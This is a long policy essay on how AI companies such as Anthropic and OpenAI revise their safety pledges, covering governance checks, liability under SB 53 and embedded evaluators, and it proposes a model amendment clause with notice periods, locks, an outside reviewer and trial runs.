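Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reports that the trust can stop company decisions. To stop a change to the safety policy, it would have to act through its directors, either by choosing people who oppose weakening the policy or by removing those who had approved the change. This is slower and less precise than a veto. If the board approved a change and Anthropic released a model on the same day, the trust would have to decide afterwards whether the change justified dismissing directors.

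The trust's majority is also vulnerable. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026) explains that the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the trust's choice for one of the four seats, or its removal of that director without cause. The company's employees then vote on the appointment or removal. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, will sit on the committee.

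Suppose the trust wanted to remove this director for supporting a weaker policy. If the committee refused and the employees sided with the committee, the director would stay and could form a majority of four with the three directors the founders elect. Mowshowitz therefore writes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. But the employees might side with the trust, since they are among the people who rely most on safety pledges. Their vote is a real outside check on management, though many of them would also gain from a higher share price.

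It is harder to establish who can change the trust's own powers. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), Anthropic's charter before the listing allowed the trust's special share to become ordinary stock only if the trust and large majorities of several classes of shareholders agreed. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a commentary on an earlier charter, adds that Anthropic could not disempower the trust while that share existed. These terms entrenched the trust's powers under company law, a protection no safety framework has.

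There may be another way round it, however. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a supermajority of investors had power over the trust, and Anthropic disclosed in 2023 that a large enough majority could change the trust without the trustees' consent. loops could not find this provision in the charter and presumed that it was in the trust agreement, which was not public in October. If such a vote works like a general shareholder vote after the listing, it cannot succeed without the founders, who hold 50.1 per cent. They could then stop other investors from changing the trust, but this would not protect it from changes the founders wanted.

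The charter required Anthropic to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The earlier charter required five days' notice before a transfer of half the voting stock. But Anthropic has not promised the trust any fixed notice period before weakening the safety policy.

The trustees' expertise is another limit. They are a global health specialist, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, a national security expert and a physicist. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. The trustees may judge well whether a process was fair, but they would need technical advice to tell whether redefining an AI research threshold clarified or weakened it.

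Anthropic's directors also have a legal duty because the company is a *public benefit corporation*. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes this duty as balancing shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. The duty protects directors who keep an expensive pledge, because investors cannot easily sue them for giving up profit.

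A shareholder who thinks the directors have ignored this balance can sue under Delaware law. In an unlisted company, those suing need at least 2 per cent of the shares, which would cost $30 billion in a company worth $1.5 trillion. In a listed company, $2 million worth of shares is enough, or about 22,500 shares at the price of $88.91 that Zinner gives for 20 November. Listing has therefore made such a case much easier to bring. It would still be hard to win, because courts accept a decision if the directors were informed, had no personal interest in it and reached a conclusion that a sensible person could reach.

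### The attorneys general and OpenAI

OpenAI began as a charity, so the attorneys general of Delaware and California could object when it restructured its business in October 2025. They let it go ahead on conditions. The business became a public benefit corporation under the control of the charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation. Delaware's conditions include the following:

- The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
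- On safety and security, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' profits.
- A safety committee of the foundation can halt the release of a model even where OpenAI's risk thresholds would permit it.
- The committee's chair sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's.
- The attorney general receives advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance.

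The committee's power to halt a release is an unusual check on weakened pledges. OpenAI's chief executive can loosen the Preparedness Framework, but the committee can still block a model that the looser version allows. However, the committee doesn't have to use this power. It may also be less independent than it appears, because Delaware requires only two of the foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, to stay off the company's board.

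OpenAI probably has to give notice if it wants to change who controls the company or what the committee can do. The duty is much less likely to cover a new testing rule, which is not normally a matter of corporate governance. If so, the attorney general would hear in advance about a plan to abolish the committee, but not about the revisions the committee might want to block.

OpenAI also needs outside approval to change these conditions. An academic told Fortune that it would be no surprise if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement, should its structure make it hard to sell shares at a good price. The attorneys general have legal power and do not depend on the company, but as elected officials they have other goals too. California's attorney general, for example, counted OpenAI's promise to stay in the state among the company's concessions. Other developers may never face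 such conditions, since the attorneys general were able to intervene because OpenAI began as a charity.

### Does liability make pledges vaguer?

A law that punishes companies for breaking precise promises may encourage them to make vague ones. Cukierman and colleagues describe a similar effect in exchange-rate policy, where the consequences of breaking a commitment discourage policymakers from making one.

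Court decisions give lawyers some reason to prefer vague wording. After Hewlett-Packard's chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned in 2010 over breaches of the company's code of ethics, shareholders sued, claiming the code had misled them. A federal appeals court ruled against them in 2017, treating the code as a statement of aspirations rather than a claim that everyone followed it. OpenAI also relied partly on ambiguous wording in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute.

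Developers have also separated their legal promises from their voluntary ones. Anthropic calls the Responsible Scaling Policy its "voluntary framework" and addresses SB 53 in a separate compliance framework. The voluntary policy avoids the law's definition of catastrophic risk. OpenAI has a similar pair of documents. A company can therefore keep its most ambitious promises out of the document it offers to regulators.

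This separation may not protect a company completely. SB 53 defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, so the attorney general could argue that the voluntary policy counts as one too. The law also bans materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, whichever document they appear in, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith.

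Competition, which Anthropic gave as its main reason for dropping its pause commitment, explains the change better than worry about liability does. Anthropic dropped the commitment about eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, but Zhu dates the first version of the compliance framework to December 2025, so Anthropic had already separated the two documents. A maximum fine of $1 million is also a weak motive compared with the cost of pausing development.

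Legal duties also appear to make some promises more precise. Zhu reports that Anthropic's compliance framework promises a changelog with justifications within 30 days of a material update. The company's voluntary policy does not require justifications, and OpenAI's two documents differ in a similar way. However, Anthropic's promise follows SB 53 almost word for word, which suggests that the company promised little more than the law required. Developers face much less pressure to be precise where SB 53 only requires them to describe their approach, as it does for danger thresholds.

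SB 53 doesn't prohibit companies from weakening their commitments, so they have less reason to avoid making precise ones. A developer that regrets a precise commitment can delete it and publish a justification within 30 days. It risks a penalty for breaking the commitment while it is in force, but not for having made it. If the law required advance notice or outside approval for such changes, precise commitments would be harder to withdraw, and lawyers would have a stronger reason to advise against making them.

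## Drafting an amendment clause for an AI company

An amendment clause for a safety pledge needs nine parts, and most of them depend on another part. For example, a notice period achieves nothing if the company can shorten it the day before amending the pledge. Any figure in the clause, such as 120 days' notice, is a matter of judgement, because no experiment has varied the length of notice and treaties show only what negotiators chose.

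### Core commitments and operational details

Zhu counted 69 commitments in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy and 41 in the Beta version of OpenAI's framework. A company that had to give months of notice before changing any of them would find it hard to improve its tests. The clause should protect a short list of *core* commitments and require only an ordinary changelog entry for changes to the other, *operational* provisions. Amador and colleagues' savings model supports a fixed minimum with freedom above it, and Lutz found that American states amended long constitutions more often than short ones.

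Suppose a core commitment bars the release of any model that gives a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon, unless outside testers find that its safeguards work. The operational provisions name a biology test and set the score, say 60 out of 100, above which the commitment applies. The company can replace an outdated test within a week, but it could also raise the score to 95, which would exempt most of its models without changing the commitment's wording. A change to an operational provision should therefore count as a change to the core if it alters what a core commitment requires.

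Someone has to decide which provisions deserve more protection, and Sweden's government thought this extremely difficult. Listing them in advance leads to fewer disputes but leaves everything else less protected. A company that writes its own list will also be tempted to omit the commitments it expects to regret, though outsiders can at least see what is missing as soon as the company publishes it.

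Zhu treats a list after "including" as a promise to cover every item named, and a list after "for example" as illustration only. Core commitments should use "including", so that dropping a named item counts as a change.

### Quick strengthenings, slow weakenings

An amendment that strengthens the pledge should take effect as soon as the company publishes it, but one that weakens the pledge should take effect only after a delay. A mistaken weakening is harder to reverse than a mistaken strengthening, because customers and investors soon depend on the models it allows. Magic's rule for raising its danger thresholds shows that a developer can restrict changes in one direction with a single sentence.

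Zhu's percentages imply that developers strengthened in some ways and weakened in others roughly one in six of the existing commitments they changed. For example, a company might replace background checks on its staff with better encryption of its model weights, and only a specialist could say whether the weights were safer afterwards. Zhu's coding rule, which counts every mixed change as a weakening, is a sensible default. But an outside reviewer should be able to certify that a particular change doesn't materially increase risk, in which case it can take effect at once.

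A company could get around a one-way rule by bundling a weakening with a new commitment. It might announce valuable new risk reports and the end of its pause commitment together, and present them as inseparable. The clause should treat each commitment separately, so that the reports begin immediately while the pause commitment stays in force for the notice period. The company could then withhold the reports until the notice period ends, and no amendment clause can prevent that.

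The main drawback is that companies may hesitate to make new commitments if they can't easily drop them. They can avoid this by setting an end date when they make a commitment they are unsure about. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model in AI research, which Amodei called an experiment, would be a good candidate for an end date.

### How much notice to give

The notice period should last longer than the commercial advantage the company would gain from weakening the pledge. Amodei thinks leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, which suggests a period of about 120 days.

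If releasing a blocked model is again worth $100 million a month until competitors catch up, 120 days' notice removes the whole gain when they need three months, and about $400 million of the $500 million gain when they need five. A company correcting a mistake that would otherwise last three years loses only about 11 per cent of the benefit by waiting.

A company could evade the rule by giving notice of changes that weaken its pledge before it needs them, then keeping them in reserve. North Korea did something similar when it suspended its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and revived it almost ten years later. A notice should therefore lapse if the company withdraws it. Objectors also need time to use their powers. BP's shareholders lacked that time when the company announced its new strategy after the deadline for their proposals.

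The drawback of a 120-day wait is that some real mistakes will stay in force for four months. If developers' leads over one another shrink, the wait will be longer than necessary, and the company will have to follow the slow procedure to shorten it.

### A lock when a model is close

Anthropic narrowed a security standard eight days before first applying it, and reworded its AI research threshold seven days before the date of its next assessment. A *lock* would prevent a company from announcing such changes once a model is near the relevant threshold. Similarly, under the Ottawa landmine treaty, a state at war cannot leave until the war ends.

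The lock has to begin more than one notice period before a model reaches the threshold. If it began only three months before, a company that saw the model coming five months ahead could give 120 days' notice and have the weaker rule in place on time. A lock that begins six months ahead prevents this. It should cover the definition of the threshold as well as the safeguard, because changing the definition could exempt the model from the safeguard.

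The lock also needs an end. Once one of a company's models has crossed a threshold, most of its later models probably will too. A lock that lasted as long as models stayed above the threshold would therefore probably be permanent, and the company couldn't fix any mistake in the safeguard. The lock could instead end when the safeguard has operated in full for six months. By then the company would have evidence about how well the safeguard works, so outsiders could judge a proposed change better.

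A company can evade the lock by denying that its model is close, so the outside reviewer should be able to start the lock as well. Williams and Freund noticed the same incentive under Anthropic's old policy. The rule will be hardest on a company that finds a flaw in a safeguard it has never used, because the company will have to run the flawed version for six months unless the reviewer certifies the correction.

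### Veto, delay or published opinion

An outside reviewer could have the power to block an amendment that weakens the pledge, to delay it, or only to publish an opinion on it. The table compares these powers for a bad amendment that would be worth $100 million a month to the company, assuming that the reviewer objects and the company goes ahead as soon as it is allowed to.

| Reviewer's power | Company's gain if the benefit lasts 3 months | Company's gain if it lasts 36 months |
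|---|---|---|
| Veto | $0 | $0 |
| Delay of 365 days | $0 | $2.4 billion |
| Published opinion, with 120 days' notice | $0 | $3.2 billion |

Only a veto stops a company that has a lasting motive to amend its pledge, but a reviewer can be wrong. If the pledge contains a mistake and the reviewer opposes fixing it, a veto costs the company the full $3.6 billion, a year's delay costs $1.2 billion, and an opinion costs about $400 million because of the notice period. In the theoretical example with evenly spread costs, a reviewer with a veto did better than a ban on amendment only if the reviewer was wrong less than about 30% of the time, and nobody knows how often a reviewer of AI safety pledges would be wrong.

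A power to delay is probably the best place to start. Britain's House of Lords can delay most bills for about a year but cannot block them forever. A company could similarly let an amendment that weakens its pledge take effect after 120 days if the reviewer approves it, and after 365 days if not. The reviewer then could not make a mistake permanent, which is what Elster feared from independent bodies that "run amok".

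A published opinion can have some effect even if the reviewer can't enforce it. For example, METR (2026) released an updated review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that covered changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public version. But a company could still go ahead despite a negative opinion if it were willing to accept the criticism.

### Who appoints and pays the reviewer

A reviewer whom the chief executive can replace is of little use, as the one-year terms on OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group show. A body outside management should appoint the reviewer for a fixed term. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust could do this, since the policy already requires the trust to approve outside reviewers of risk reports. Other developers could use a regulator or a panel chosen by several universities.

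Payment for independent evaluation is harder to arrange. In September 2026 Anthropic chose the consultancy Accenture to evaluate its models from inside the company. Stanciuc reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, although the company said that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding product, Claude Code. Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no settled system for funding independent evaluation exists yet.

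A company could pay the reviewer's fee for the whole term into an account it doesn't control. The reviewer could then refuse an amendment that weakens the pledge without losing income, though they might still worry about being reappointed. A single long term would remove that worry too. Reviewers should also have to wait before taking a job at the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes cooling-off periods among its rules for outside assessors.

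### Could METR's staff at Anthropic do it?

*Embedded evaluators* are outsiders who work inside an AI company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun this work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company gave six people equipment and office space. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their conclusions but can require them to remove some sensitive information.

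These evaluators have much of the knowledge an approver would need. They see evidence that outsiders never see, and could use it to tell whether a model was near a threshold or whether a test measured nothing. METR is also unusually independent financially. It relies on donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies, although they give it large amounts of free model use.

SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that this is not enough because METR has too few people, some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit. SE Gyges also objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. A fixed term and an enforceable contract could largely solve the problem of revocation, but not the problem of social ties.

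An earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, said that METR had not meant to claim it was auditing anyone or providing meaningful oversight. Evaluators who depend on a company for access also have a reason to avoid disputes with it, and the power to delay the company's plans would create more potential disputes.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that people are talking about "verifying" and "auditing" before there are settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. A reviewer can still check whether a company listed all its changes and kept to its dates, but whether weakening a commitment increases risk would often be a matter of opinion.

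The terms for embedded evaluators have also changed. In September, Amodei promised that evaluators could publish without Anthropic's editorial control (Nolan, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, 2026). A month later, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) found that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because the companies were worried about trade secrets. Whether Anthropic's final right to redact counts as editorial control is debatable.

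OpenAI's retreat is clearer, since its chief executive promised evaluators employee-level access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the resulting pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but thought the pilot fell short of the promise. OpenAI can ask one of them, Apollo Research, to remove confidential evidence behind its conclusions, though not just because a finding is unfavourable. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), its staff may publicly explain the limits on their work, which is a useful protection.

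The OpenAI assignments are also short. Apollo Research's team will stay for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, which would end well before a 120-day notice period expired.

Embedded evaluators are better suited to supplying evidence than to approving amendments. A separate reviewer could ask METR's staff whether a model was close to a threshold and what a safeguard had achieved, then decide whether to approve the amendment. METR would not have to judge the results of a weakening it had approved, and the company could not punish the reviewer by withdrawing METR's access. The core commitments should include the terms on which the evaluators work, so that cutting their access counts as a weakening.

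### A list of every changed commitment

Each announcement should come with a redline and a list of every changed commitment, with the direction of each change and the reason for it. Zhu found that most changes were hard to identify from developers' ordinary accounts, and proposed the list as a remedy. Deleted or moved commitments are especially easy to miss. On the strict reading, companies did not disclose 23 of 31 removals and six of eight moves to other documents.

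An entry for Anthropic's May 2025 revision might have looked like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Commitment | Security standard for models that could help people make biological or chemical weapons |
| Old exclusion | "Highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" |
| New exclusion | All sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state |
| Direction | Weaker |
| Reason | Few employees could steal the weights, so they add little to the risk |
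| New evidence since the last version | None |

The last row is the most important. Robison's experiments suggest that an unsupported explanation helps little once critics point to an ulterior motive. A company that has to write "none" there may look harder for evidence, or drop the change.

The clause can penalise an incomplete list by giving unlisted changes no effect, so that the old commitment stays in force. Without this rule, a company could apologise for an omission and keep the benefit. A company could still bury an important change among many trivial ones, so the list should put changes to core commitments first. The company should also deposit each version of its pledge with an outside archive, because readers can't check a list against a text that the company has withdrawn. The Midas Project already runs a public log of edits to AI companies' policies, including unannounced edits.

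The list requires little more than staff time. An entry may occasionally reveal something useful to an attacker, in which case the company can shorten it and give the reviewer the full version.

### An emergency route that ends by itself

Some corrections can't wait 120 days. Kydland and Prescott proposed making rules slow to change except in emergencies, but the British Treasury's power to instruct the Bank of England in "extreme economic circumstances" shows how much a vague exception can cover.

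A narrower version would let a company suspend a commitment for 30 days if obeying it would cause immediate, serious danger. The commitment would resume on day 31 without a vote, unless the reviewer extended the suspension, which only the reviewer could do and only once. Without an automatic end date, a company that had stopped running an expensive safeguard would have a strong reason to prolong the suspension.

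The clause should state what doesn't count as an emergency. SBTi's rules for climate targets don't accept cost alone as an excuse, and an AI company's clause could exclude both cost and competition. It should also bar the company from using a suspension to release a model. The most likely abuse is that the company declares a series of emergencies under different names, which the reviewer could expose but might not be able to stop. The drawback of these limits is that a company facing a danger the drafters didn't foresee may have to break its clause openly and defend the breach afterwards.

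### Old rules for models trained under them

Even with a notice period, a company could finish a model, announce weaker rules, and release the model under them four months later. A survival clause prevents this by keeping models under the rules that applied when their training began. The Energy Charter Treaty protects existing investments in a similar way, and the FTC objected when Gateway Learning applied a new privacy policy to information it had collected under the old one.

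Twelve months is probably long enough, because newer models will have overtaken most of the affected ones by then. A company might try to escape its obligations by giving an old model a little extra training and calling it new, so the clause should give any model built from an older one the older model's starting date. OpenAI's framework already lets adapted models benefit from an earlier finding that the original was below the High threshold, so it would be consistent for them to inherit the original's obligations too.

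During those twelve months the company has to follow two sets of rules at once. This is a nuisance for engineers, and the company may have to keep running a useless test on old models after dropping it for new ones. The reviewer could resolve the clearest cases by certifying those changes as harmless.

### A clause that covers itself

A self-entrenched amendment clause can be changed only through the procedure it sets out. Hungary's four-fifths rule was not self-entrenched, so Fidesz could delete it with a two-thirds vote. Section 7A in New South Wales was self-entrenched, and it survived. The old version of the clause should govern every change until the new version takes effect.

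The clause also needs to count indirect changes, such as redefining a term or replacing the reviewer. Promises outside the document are harder to cover, as Amodei's essays show. If a company wants people to rely on such a promise, it should move it into the core list.

If the reviewer can delay changes but not veto them, the clause's self-entrenchment lasts only as long as the delay. A company could give notice that it was abolishing the entire clause and be free of it after 365 days, even if the reviewer objected. Staff, customers and legislators would have that year to respond. A badly chosen number in the clause could take just as long to correct, so the company should get the reviewer's approval before adopting the clause, much as Sweden met its own new threshold.

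### A model clause

The following draft, of roughly 245 words, combines the nine parts.

1. This clause governs every change to the Core Commitments in Annex A, to any definition or test that alters what they require, to the Reviewer's role, and to this clause. Withdrawing or replacing this policy is a change.
2. A strengthening takes effect on publication. Any other change is a Weakening unless the Reviewer certifies that it does not materially increase risk.
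3. A Weakening takes effect 120 days after publication if the Reviewer approves it, and otherwise after 365 days. A withdrawn notice lapses.
4. Once a model may be within six months of a threshold, the company may not announce a Weakening of that threshold or its safeguards until those safeguards have operated in full for six months.
5. Each notice must contain a redline and list every changed commitment with its direction, reason and evidence. Unlisted changes have no effect.
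6. If obeying a Core Commitment would cause immediate serious danger, the company may suspend it for 30 days. It must tell the Reviewer within one day and the public within three. The Reviewer may extend the suspension once, by 30 days. Cost and competition are not dangers, and the company may not release a model in reliance on a suspension.
7. Models whose training began before a Weakening takes effect stay under the earlier text for 12 months afterwards.
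8. A body the company does not control appoints the Reviewer for four years. The company must pay the full fee in advance and may not dismiss the Reviewer.

### Trial run: Anthropic's revision of May 2025

Anthropic published its narrower security standard on 14 May 2025, effective the same day, and released Claude Opus 4 under it on 22 May. Suppose the model clause had been in force and the standard had been a core commitment.

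Anthropic's quickest lawful route would have been to ask the outside reviewer to certify that the change didn't materially increase risk, which Anthropic had in effect already argued publicly. If the reviewer had agreed, the change could have taken effect at once, and the clause would have delayed Anthropic only by the time needed to persuade the reviewer.

If the reviewer had disagreed, the lock would have blocked the change, because Anthropic was about to apply the safeguards as a precaution. Anthropic would have had to meet the stricter standard, use the policy's rule on interim measures, or postpone the release. If it had met the stricter standard on 22 May, it could have announced the weakening on 22 November 2025. The change could then have taken effect no earlier than 22 March 2026 with the reviewer's approval, or 22 November 2026 without it.

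This is severe if Anthropic was right about insiders. Anthropic would have had to spot the problem by about 22 November 2024, only 38 days after it published the standard, to avoid the lock. The example shows how much the clause depends on a competent reviewer. The clause would have added little to disclosure, since Anthropic published both a redline and its reasons.

### Trial run: Anthropic's revision of February 2026

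Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and removed the pause commitment. Zhu traced 86 material changes, of which 56 weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, 4 strengthened one and 26 were additions. Under the model clause, the 30 strengthenings and additions, including the new risk reports, could have taken effect on 24 February 2026. Any weakening of a core commitment would have had to wait until 24 June 2026 with the reviewer's approval, or 24 February 2027 without it.

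The clause would have greatly changed what Anthropic had to disclose. The changelog in Anthropic's policy has a two-sentence entry for version 3.0, and the second sentence links to a separate explanation. In that explanation, Anthropic didn't state that it had ended its promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. It also didn't connect the removal of the security-audit commitments with their reappearance in a compliance document. If these had been core commitments, both would have stayed in force until Anthropic listed the changes.

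The lock would have caused an argument, because two weeks earlier Anthropic had said it was becoming difficult to rule out that a model had crossed the lower AI research threshold. The reviewer would have had to decide whether a model might, by 24 August, cross the higher threshold, which required stricter safeguards. METR later thought it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July had crossed a reworded version of the threshold. A cautious reviewer could therefore have blocked the part of the revision about AI research.

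Even with approval in June, the survival rule would have kept models already in training under the old pause commitment until 24 June 2027. They would still have been under it in November 2026, when Anthropic announced that its rate of progress had met the newer threshold. If one of those models had crossed the old threshold, Anthropic would have had to either hold it back until stricter safeguards were ready or publicly invoke the old escape clause about reckless rivals.

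Whether this would have been good depends on whether the collective action argument is right, which an amendment clause can't settle. If a pause by Anthropic would only have let careless developers set the pace, the clause would have done harm. But it would have required Anthropic to put the argument to an outside reviewer in February, before the commitment was blocking anything, and given outsiders four months to question the company's estimate of the benefits of continuing. A company that knew it was subject to this clause might also have revised its policy earlier, or promised less in 2023.

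### Trial run: an invented emergency

Suppose a core commitment requires a company to use a particular monitoring system to record everything its models do. After the system has run for a year, an engineer finds that attackers could use it to copy the model weights.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 5 March 2027 | The company switches the system off |
| 6 March | It must have told the reviewer |
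| 8 March | It must have told the public, and may leave out details that would help an attacker |
| 4 April | The suspension ends unless the reviewer extends it |
| 4 May | The extended suspension ends |

The clause doesn't delay the urgent step. If the company builds a replacement that records just as much, it can adopt the replacement as soon as the reviewer certifies it. If the company wants to stop recording altogether and gives notice on 8 March, the change can't take effect before 6 July. For the 63 days from 4 May, the company would have to repair the system, use a replacement or switch the models off.

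Now suppose the monitoring system works properly, but a rival releases a better model on 5 March and the company wants to save computing power by recording less. Competition doesn't qualify for the emergency route, so the company has to give 120 days' notice and explain its reasons.

### Three objections

Companies will probably promise less if they can't easily take a promise back, a point Cukierman and colleagues made about exchange rates. But a shorter list can still protect people better. If a company makes ten commitments and each has a 50 per cent chance of surviving a difficult year, people can expect five to survive. If it makes six and each has a 90 per cent chance, they can expect 5.4. With only five commitments at 90 per cent, the figure falls to 4.5, so the clause does harm if it leads companies to promise much less. The short core list and the option to exit after a year are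 meant to limit that effect. Outsiders would also know from the first day which promises a company was willing to protect, so they wouldn't take a job there because of a promise it might easily drop.

Another objection is that AI changes too fast for 120 days' notice. Anthropic issued four revisions in the 97 days from 2 April to 8 July 2026, so the first notice would still have been running when the last revision appeared. But the delay would only have applied to changes that weakened a core commitment, so the new powers for the trust in version 3.2 could have taken effect at once. The objection is strongest for definitions. Anthropic writes that its AI research threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and a company that discovers a badly worded threshold shouldn't have to keep it for months. The reviewer's certificate solves this problem if the reviewer can answer in days. The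 speed of AI is also a reason for delay, because a model released under a hastily weakened commitment may be in wide use before anyone finds the mistake.

Finally, a company can ignore its own clause, but anyone could then prove the breach by comparing two dates. Today, a company can weaken a pledge without breaking its rules. Anthropic already pays for an outside review, about once a year, of whether it followed the main procedures in its policy, and that review could also cover the dates of amendments. Anthropic has also promised not to impose agreements that would discourage staff from publicly raising safety concerns. These measures make a breach more embarrassing, but they don't stop a company that is willing to accept the embarrassment.

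### Which parts need law or contract

A company can carry out some parts of the clause by itself, but the other parts bind it only to the extent that a person or court can hold it to them.

| Part | What the company can do alone | What would make it hold |
|---|---|---|
| Core list, redline and list of changes | Publish them, so that anyone can compare them with the text | A law that punishes a developer for not following its own framework |
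| Notice, lock, emergency limits and survival | Promise them and publish the dates | A statute, or contracts with customers |
| Outside reviewer | Choose one and publish its opinions | A fixed-term contract with the fee paid in advance, or the company's charter |
| Self-entrenchment | Include the wording | A charter or contract that management cannot change alone |

California's SB 53 offers some support for all of these if the clause is part of the framework the law requires, though the law's fines are small. A legislature could do more by requiring companies to give notice before they weaken a pledge, and it could bind competitors at the same time.

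People have proposed using contracts to make AI companies' promises enforceable. In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues suggest that AI developers bind themselves in advance to give away part of any extremely large profits. Committing in advance is useful for safety pledges too, because a company will accept an obligation more readily before it knows how burdensome it will be.

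A safety contract needs someone who will enforce it. A customer might not, because the company can offer it a discount in return for dropping the testing requirement. The contract could instead give rights to outsiders, such as staff or a charity. England's Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 lets people enforce a contract they didn't sign if it expressly says they may. Once those people have relied on the term, the signatories generally can't remove it without their consent, unless the contract provides otherwise. People who join a company because of its pledge lack this kind of protection. Because a court would struggle to put a monetary value on their loss, the contract should also allow them to seek an order that the company follow its procedure.

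The company could also put down a deposit that it loses if it breaks the clause. In 1990, the economists Robert Costanza and Charles Perrings proposed *assurance bonds* for environmental risks, under which a firm deposits enough money to cover the worst damage it might cause and gets it back if the damage doesn't happen. No company could cover the damage from an AI catastrophe, but it could make a deposit against breaking its amendment procedure. Suppose an early release would earn the company $300 million, and there is a 60 per cent chance that an arbitrator would find a breach and take the deposit. The deposit has to exceed $500 million to make the breach unprofitable, since 0.6 × 500 = 300.

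Lenders can play a similar role. The Italian energy company Enel sold bonds whose interest rate would rise if it missed a climate target, and it had to pay more after missing its emissions target for 2023. An AI developer could borrow on terms that raise its interest rate if it weakens a core commitment without proper notice. The extra interest would go to the lenders rather than be wasted, which makes it the better kind of penalty in the theoretical example. But the lenders would profit from a breach, so someone else should decide whether one has happened.
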